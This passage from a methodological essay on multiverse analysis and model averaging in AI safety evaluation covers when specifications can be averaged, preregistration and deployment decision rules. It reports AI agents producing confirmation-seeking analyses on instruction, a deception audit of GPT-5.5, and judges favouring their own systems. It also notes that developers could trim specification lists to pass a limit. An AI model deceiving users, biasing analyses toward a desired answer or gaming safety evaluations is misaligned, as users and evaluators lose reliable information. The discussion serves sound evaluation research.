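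Slez (2019), in *The Difference Between Instability and Uncertainty*, objected that this confuses numerical variation with statistical uncertainty. An estimate can change a lot when the analyst switches to a model that the data almost rule out. Suppose one model estimates an effect of 5 and another estimates 15, each with a standard error of 1, and the data favour the first by 99 to 1. Equal weights give an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 5.1, while Bayesian weights from equal priors give an average of 5.1 with a standard deviation of 1.4. Slez used simulations and real examples to argue that equal weighting tends to overstate uncertainty and usually produces worse estimates than conventional model averaging.

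Young (2019), in *The Difference Between Causal Analysis and Predictive Models*, replied that weighting by fit may suit prediction but not causal estimation. A model can predict the outcome well and still give a biased estimate of the effect, for example because it includes a variable the analyst should have left out. Young also objected that Slez's approach discards almost all the alternatives before readers can see them.

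The fatigue example supports Young on this point. Del Giudice and Gangestad publish enough correlations to compare regressions of depression on age, pain and a combination of the three better measures of inflammation, with and without fatigue. The estimated effect of inflammation is 0.12 without fatigue and −0.04 with it. But fatigue is an excellent predictor of depression, so the marginal likelihood of the regression with fatigue is roughly 10³⁰ times higher, by a standard approximation. Bayesian model averaging would therefore put practically all its weight on the estimate with the wrong sign. Equal weights would at least leave the disagreement visible, though the average of 0.04 is also far too low.

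Western (2018), in *Comment*, had already discussed Bayes, model uncertainty and learning from data, and Muñoz and Young (2018), in *Rejoinder*, had asked whether analysts can weight models by their probability of being true. The answer depends on how the models differ. Slez's argument is convincing when they are rival descriptions of the same data and a better fit is a sign of a more accurate estimate. But it fails when the models differ in their causal assumptions, because no one can tell from a regression's fit whether fatigue causes depression or results from it.

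Bayesian weights would not have helped the code-review study either. Dividing the same reviews into 7-day or 45-day periods produces different datasets, so marginal likelihoods can't be compared across them. The two fitting methods estimate the same model. Only the limit on control variables creates competing models of the same data, and Young's objection would apply to the weights on those models.

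### AI agents as analysts

Running thousands of specifications used to require either a programmer to list them or many teams of researchers. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used AI agents instead. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, then cleaned the data, chose a statistical model and decided whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. The three datasets covered red cards in football, a METR trial of AI-assisted programming, and American election surveys. Four AI systems from 2025 acted as analysts under five sets of instructions, ranging from scepticism about the hypothesis to an order to maximise the evidence for it.

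The agents completed 4,946 analyses, of which 3,303 passed an audit by another AI agent. Results varied widely even among those that passed. On the election data, estimates ranged from negative to positive. This variation is easier to interpret than the variation in the code-review study, because every agent was told to estimate the same quantity.

Changing the instructions from the most sceptical to the most confirmation-seeking raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on the election data and by 66 on the programming trial. The data didn't change with the instructions, so the share of analyses that agree can't measure how strongly the data support a hypothesis. Most of the shift came from telling the agents to search for support. Telling them only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

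A user can also search without giving biased instructions. If 10% of neutral analyses support a hypothesis, a user who runs 20 independent ones has an 88% chance of getting at least one supporting result to publish. Auditing each analysis wouldn't prevent this, although it does catch some cruder searching. The auditor rejected 57% of analyses under the most confirmation-seeking instructions, compared with 21% under the sceptical ones, which narrowed the gap in support but didn't close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, so it may have missed some of the same errors they did.

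Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the agents' exact prompts with the code and data, and reporting the whole distribution of results. They also used agents to test how completely a published analysis had been described. They gave the agents one human team's documented specification for analysing the football data and let them make the choices it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so the team's undocumented choices made little difference to its result.

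## Which choices can be averaged, and whether nesting decides it

Bayesian model averaging works for the number of strata, the number of bins and the curve used to estimate a time horizon, but not for harm cut-offs, sets of prompts or sets of tasks. Nesting does not explain this difference, because analysts routinely average models that are not nested, and some nested models give a misleading average.

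### The case for nesting

A model is nested in a larger one if fixing some of the larger model's parameters produces the smaller model. A calibration curve with five equal-sized bins is nested in one with ten, because setting the accuracies equal in bins 1 and 2, bins 3 and 4, and so on gives the five-bin curve.

Nesting has advantages. Nested models describe the same data, and their shared parameters often keep their meaning. The largest model is true whenever a smaller one is, so it is easier to believe that at least one candidate is true. In classical statistics, the standard likelihood ratio test is also valid only when one model is nested in the other. A harm cut-off of 3 is not nested in a cut-off of 4, because an analyst cannot turn the second into the first by fixing a parameter. One could reasonably conclude that an average over evaluation designs combines unrelated numbers.

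The averaging formula doesn't require the models to be nested. Each model only needs to assign a probability to the observed data, and the weights depend on how those probabilities compare.

Strata are a counterexample. Five equal-sized strata have boundaries at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles of the propensity score. Seven have theirs at about the 14th, 29th, 43rd, 57th, 71st and 86th, so neither division is a refinement of the other. Orihara and Momozaki nevertheless average over every number of strata up to a maximum, which they set at 40 for their largest samples. Only 79 of the 741 pairs of values between 2 and 40 are nested. The results are not unusual at the values that break the nesting. In the constructed example with 800 subjects, the bias is 0.56 points with five strata, 0.29 with seven and 0.14 with ten.

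The choice of covariates can also be averaged over. Zigler and Dominici (2014), in *Uncertainty in Propensity Score Estimation*, average a treatment effect over propensity score models that include different patient characteristics. They used the method to compare surgery with non-surgical treatment for brain tumours among 2,606 Medicare patients. A model with age and income, for example, is not nested in one with age and tumour size. With ten characteristics, there are 1,024 possible models, and only about 11% of pairs are nested. Cefalu, Dominici and colleagues (2016), in *Model Averaged Double Robust Estimation*, also average over models of the outcome.

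A defender of nesting could reply that the candidates only need to be nested in some larger model. Five and seven strata are both special cases of 35 strata, and the two covariate models are both special cases of one with all three characteristics. But this weaker requirement rules out almost nothing. Any two models of the same data are special cases of the mixture

λ p(D | M₁) + (1 − λ) p(D | M₂)

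which equals the first model when λ is 1 and the second when λ is 0. The requirement that remains is that both models describe the same data.

Nesting isn't sufficient either. In the simulated study of inflammation and depression, the regression without fatigue is nested in the regression with fatigue, because setting fatigue's coefficient to zero turns the second into the first. Bayesian averaging still put nearly all its weight on an estimate with the wrong sign.

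### Four conditions

Four conditions explain the cases better:

1. Every candidate estimates the same quantity.
2. Every candidate describes the same data.
3. Changing the candidate changes the probability of those data.
4. The analysts fixed the list of candidates and their prior weights before seeing any results.

Analysts can check whether options share an estimand by asking whether anyone would want the answer under each option for its own sake. No one would want a separate answer for each number of strata, but a regulator might well want separate rates of extremely harmful and mildly harmful responses from an AI system, which suggests that those rates are different estimands.

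The requirement about probability is easy to overlook because software returns weights even when the requirement isn't met. In the fatigue example, Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that the two causal models, in which fatigue either causes depression or results from it, predict the same conditional relations among the variables. The data therefore can't favour either model, however different the marginal likelihoods of the two regressions are. Zigler and Dominici designed their weights for causal questions, to reflect the data's support for a model's ability to adjust for the necessary variables.

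Outside evidence can sometimes supply the missing likelihood. In *Which Text Matters*, Feldkircher, Prostmaier and colleagues (2026) compared 45 measures of the language in 224 European Central Bank press conferences. They could not identify the best measure of tone from the texts alone, so they tested which measures tracked professional forecasters' inflation expectations, using a Bayesian method that gives each measure a probability of belonging in the model. The method selected a score built for the bank's own language and a general-purpose word list, and excluded a finance dictionary and a score from a language model. The researchers object that multiverse analyses "stop short of inference" because they don't identify which specifications the data support. This criticism is fair when there is an outside outcome to predict.

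Human labels could likewise be used to weight harm cut-offs. The calibration set in the earlier example had 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses. Suppose the testers predict each label from whether the judge's grade reached the cut-off, with uniform priors on the probability of a harmful label in each case. The labels then favour a cut-off of 3 over a cut-off of 4 by about 50,000 to 1. But in a random sample of 200 responses, 14 of them harmful, similar error rates would favour the cut-off of 4 by about 14 to 1, because false alarms matter more when harm is rare. The weights are therefore useful only if the labelled sample has the same mix of responses as the population.

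The table shows whether each case meets the first three conditions. It omits the fourth, which depends on what the analysts did rather than on the choice itself. For prompts, tasks and cut-offs, "nested" means that one set of prompts, tasks or flagged responses contains the other.

| Choice | Nested options? | One estimand | One dataset | Changes the likelihood | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
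| Number of strata | Some pairs | Yes | Yes | Only through a loss | Average |
| Covariates in a propensity score model | Some pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Average |
| Number of bins | Some pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Average the curve |
| Curve for a time horizon | Some pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Average |
| Harm cut-off without human labels | Yes | No | Yes | No | Report separately |
| Number of prompts | Yes | Yes | No | No | Use all the prompts |
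| Fatigue as a control variable | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but not for the causal question | Report separately |
| Set of tasks | Yes | No | No | No | Report separately |
| Benchmark | No | No | No | No | Report separately |

All four choices with fully nested options fail at least one condition. This is partly due to which cases are in the table, but the result would be surprising if nesting were what made averaging work.

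*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks and finds that the choice between them can lead to contradictory conclusions about safety. Its measure of agreement between rankings, which runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.10 across evaluation dimensions. Benchmarks are still perhaps the most tempting choice to average, since a single safety score is convenient. Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite of four safety benchmarks at 0.25 on a similar scale, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, and advises against using such a composite to decide on deployment.

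Averaging over AI systems can also hide large effects. Gringras tested a scaffold (software that controls how an AI system handles a task) that splits each question into parts and then combines the answers. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The pooled change across AI systems was 0.4 points.

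Reporting results separately matters less for systems that are clearly good or clearly bad. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that safety rankings were stable at the extremes, while the ranks of fine-tuned models changed substantially with the evaluation setup.

### Averaging selected results

Averaging over a list of specifications doesn't correct for how the analysts chose the list. Suppose they have ten independent, unbiased estimates with the same standard error. The lowest will be about 1.54 standard errors too low on average. If the analysts average the lowest three, the result will still be about 1.07 standard errors too low. With a true failure rate of 14% and a standard error of 2 points, they would report about 10.9% from the lowest estimate and 11.9% from the average of the lowest three.

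The average of three also looks more robust than it is, because estimates from the bottom of the range tend to be close together. Their between-specification variance would average about 0.8, compared with 2.7 for three estimates picked at random.

Bayesian weights don't solve the problem, because they add up to one over whatever list the analysts provide. In the calibration example, adding perfect calibration as a fourth candidate lowered the averaged error from 0.089 to below 0.01. Averaging can also give analysts more room to select. With ten specifications, they can choose among ten single results, but among 1,023 different lists to average over, with many possible sets of prior weights.

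### Preregistration and its costs

Analysts can prevent this kind of selection by preregistering, which means publishing a dated plan before they collect data. Preregistering also helps them interpret small effects. Gringras preregistered that differences of up to 2 percentage points would count as practically equivalent. One scaffold lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant in a study of 60,112 responses but well within that margin. Readers would have had less reason to trust the conclusion of practical equivalence if Gringras had set the margin after collecting the data.

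The same study illustrates the drawbacks. Its log contains nine departures from the plan, four of which Gringras later reversed. The others include a different main statistical model, a sixth AI system, and a configuration error that halved the output limit for scaffolded systems. The plan called for a curve with 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, but the study produced one with 18 and another with 384.

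The most serious problem was that the registered sycophancy questions asked for facts about AI systems, such as whether the system used a self-attention mechanism, and so did not test sycophancy. Gringras registered an addendum with suitable questions and kept the original ones as a control.

So a plan has to allow for corrections, and readers need a way to tell a correction from a change made to get a preferred result. Del Giudice and Gangestad accept checks on a measure's validity after data collection, provided the checks don't use the outcome. In their example, researchers may question one marker of inflammation because it barely correlates with the other markers, but not because it fails to predict depression. Similarly, evaluators can replace a badly worded prompt if they judge the wording without seeing whether the AI system failed on it.

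Preregistering a single specification also does not reduce the uncertainty about that specification. Del Giudice and Gangestad note that a registered analysis may not represent the other valid ones. If several options are defensible, the evaluators should register all of them with their prior weights.

Publishing the prompts early could let developers train on them. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the file) and releasing the prompts later. Anyone can then check that the file has not changed.

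### When the average passes but the system may not

Suppose a developer will deploy an AI system only if its failure rate is below 15%. In the example from the start, three specifications gave rates of 10%, 14% and 20%, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and standard errors of 2 points. The average is 13.2%, so the system passes. But if each specification's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the probability that the true rate exceeds 15% is

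0.5 × 0.006 + 0.3 × 0.309 + 0.2 × 0.994 ≈ 0.29

About two-thirds of that probability comes from specification C, which gave the 20% rate. With the same estimates and weights, running four times as many prompts would reduce the probability only from 29% to 25%. The developer would learn more by finding out whether C is right.

Whether 29% is acceptable depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the rate exceeds the limit, C_h the cost of deploying a system that exceeds it, and C_w the cost of withholding one that doesn't. The developer minimises the expected cost by withholding the system when

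p × C_h > (1 − p) × C_w

With p at 0.29, the developer should withhold the system if wrongly deploying it would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as wrongly withholding it. If it were ten times as bad, the developer should withhold the system at any p above 9%. The average failure rate alone is enough only when harm grows in proportion to the failure rate, with no extra harm from crossing a limit. A million harmful requests would then produce an expected 132,000 failures, however the uncertainty is spread around the average.

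A worst-case rule withholds the system if any specification exceeds the limit, so it would withhold this one because of C. The rule needs no weights, which helps when nobody can agree on them, but it also ignores good evidence. If A had a weight of 0.99 and C had 0.01, the probability of exceeding the limit would be less than 2%, and the rule would still withhold the system.

The worst-case rule also becomes stricter as the list of specifications grows. If a system's true failure rate is 12%, one unbiased specification with a standard error of 2 points would put the measured rate above the 15% limit about 7% of the time. With ten such specifications, all independent, at least one would exceed the limit about half the time. A developer could therefore shorten the list to pass, and a critic could keep adding specifications until almost any system failed.

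When specifications estimate the same quantity, the cost rule uses the evidence better, provided the weights are credible. When they estimate different quantities, a developer can set a separate limit for each. For example, a developer might tolerate a 20% rate of mildly harmful responses but not a 3% rate of extremely harmful ones.

### A published audit without weights

No published AI evaluation appears to weight its specifications by posterior probability, although a limited search could have missed one. One of the closest examples is *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), in which Microsoft researchers ran a deception audit under many specifications and reported every result without weights.

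The AI system Grok-4.3 wrote 120 scenarios in which GPT-5.5 might deceive a user, then played the user in six-turn conversations. GPT-5.5 judged the transcripts against ten criteria and found 82% free of deception. Repeating the conversations under the same specification gave rates from 82% to 87%, which the researchers treat as ordinary variation. Replacing the simulated user raised the rate to over 90%, as did requiring stronger evidence of deception.

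A different simulated user produces different conversations, so the results describe different populations. Changing the standard of evidence works like changing a harm cut-off. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for each simulated user and each standard of evidence. The judges all read the same transcripts and applied the same written definition, so they estimate the same quantity. But without human labels, the transcripts contain no evidence about which judge is right.

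The judges' results for three AI systems illustrate the danger of averaging anyway:

| System under test | GPT-5.5 as judge | Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok-4.3 as judge | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% | 85.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% | 86.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% | 71.3% |

Opus 4.7 is one point ahead of GPT-5.5 on average. If the evaluators exclude each system's verdicts on itself, a sensible precaution, the order reverses and GPT-5.5 leads by 87.5% to 81.5%. Fogliato and colleagues advise against treating a gap between systems as decisive if it is smaller than the shift from changing the specification, and the one-point gap is far smaller than that shift.

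Judges can also report similar rates while disagreeing about individual transcripts. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judged GPT-5.5, their rates differed by only two percentage points, but they disagreed on 26 of the 120 transcripts. Of the 36 that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10.

The number of criteria also matters, because a transcript fails if it violates any one of them. If a judge wrongly flagged each of ten criteria 2% of the time, independently, about 18% of honest transcripts would fail, which equals the total failure rate in the main audit. The researchers offer the underlying formula as a warning about detailed rubrics, not as an estimate of their judge's errors, but it is a good reason to settle the rubric before seeing results.

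Outside AI evaluation, statisticians have begun to combine multiverse analysis with Bayesian methods. *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis* (2024) defines its multiverse as a set of models for the same observed data, so it meets the second condition by definition. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) cites work on weighting and model averaging, but cautions that the usual summaries discard the dependence between specifications. An evaluator who weights specifications would need to check for near-copies among them.

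### A reporting procedure

Evaluators can use the conditions to sort their choices before they run a test:

1. **Define the estimand.** State the behaviour, the criterion for harm, the population of prompts and what an attacker can do. If the result will inform a decision, state the limit and the cost of each kind of error.
2. **List the choices.** Give the options for each choice, the reasons for including them and any prior weights. Publish the list, or a hash of it, before seeing results.
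3. **Report separately** when readers could want the answer under each option for its own sake. This group includes harm cut-offs, benchmarks, task sets and the weights on different topics.
4. **Fix beforehand** any choice that determines which data the evaluators collect or keep. Examples are the number of prompts, the stopping rule, the grounds for excluding a prompt and the judge's rubric.
5. **Average** when the options are rival descriptions of the same data and share an estimand, as with bins, strata and fitted curves. Use marginal likelihoods if one of the candidates could plausibly be true, and stacking if none could.
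6. **Collect more evidence** when the options share an estimand but the data can't distinguish between them. For judges, this means human labels on a random sample of responses from each AI system. Until the labels are available, show each judge's result without weights.
7. **Publish the parts of every average.** Give each specification's estimate and weight, the variance within and between specifications, the result under a second reasonable prior, and any specification that failed to run.
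8. **Log later changes.** For each one, record whether the evaluators had seen the results and whether the reason depended on them.

In the imagined safety test with 36 specifications, the evaluators would fix the number of prompts at 1,000 and average the calibration curve over the four bin counts. They would report a failure rate and a calibration error for each of the three harm thresholds. If they had human labels for a random sample of replies, they could correct the three failure rates for the judge's errors and combine them into one.
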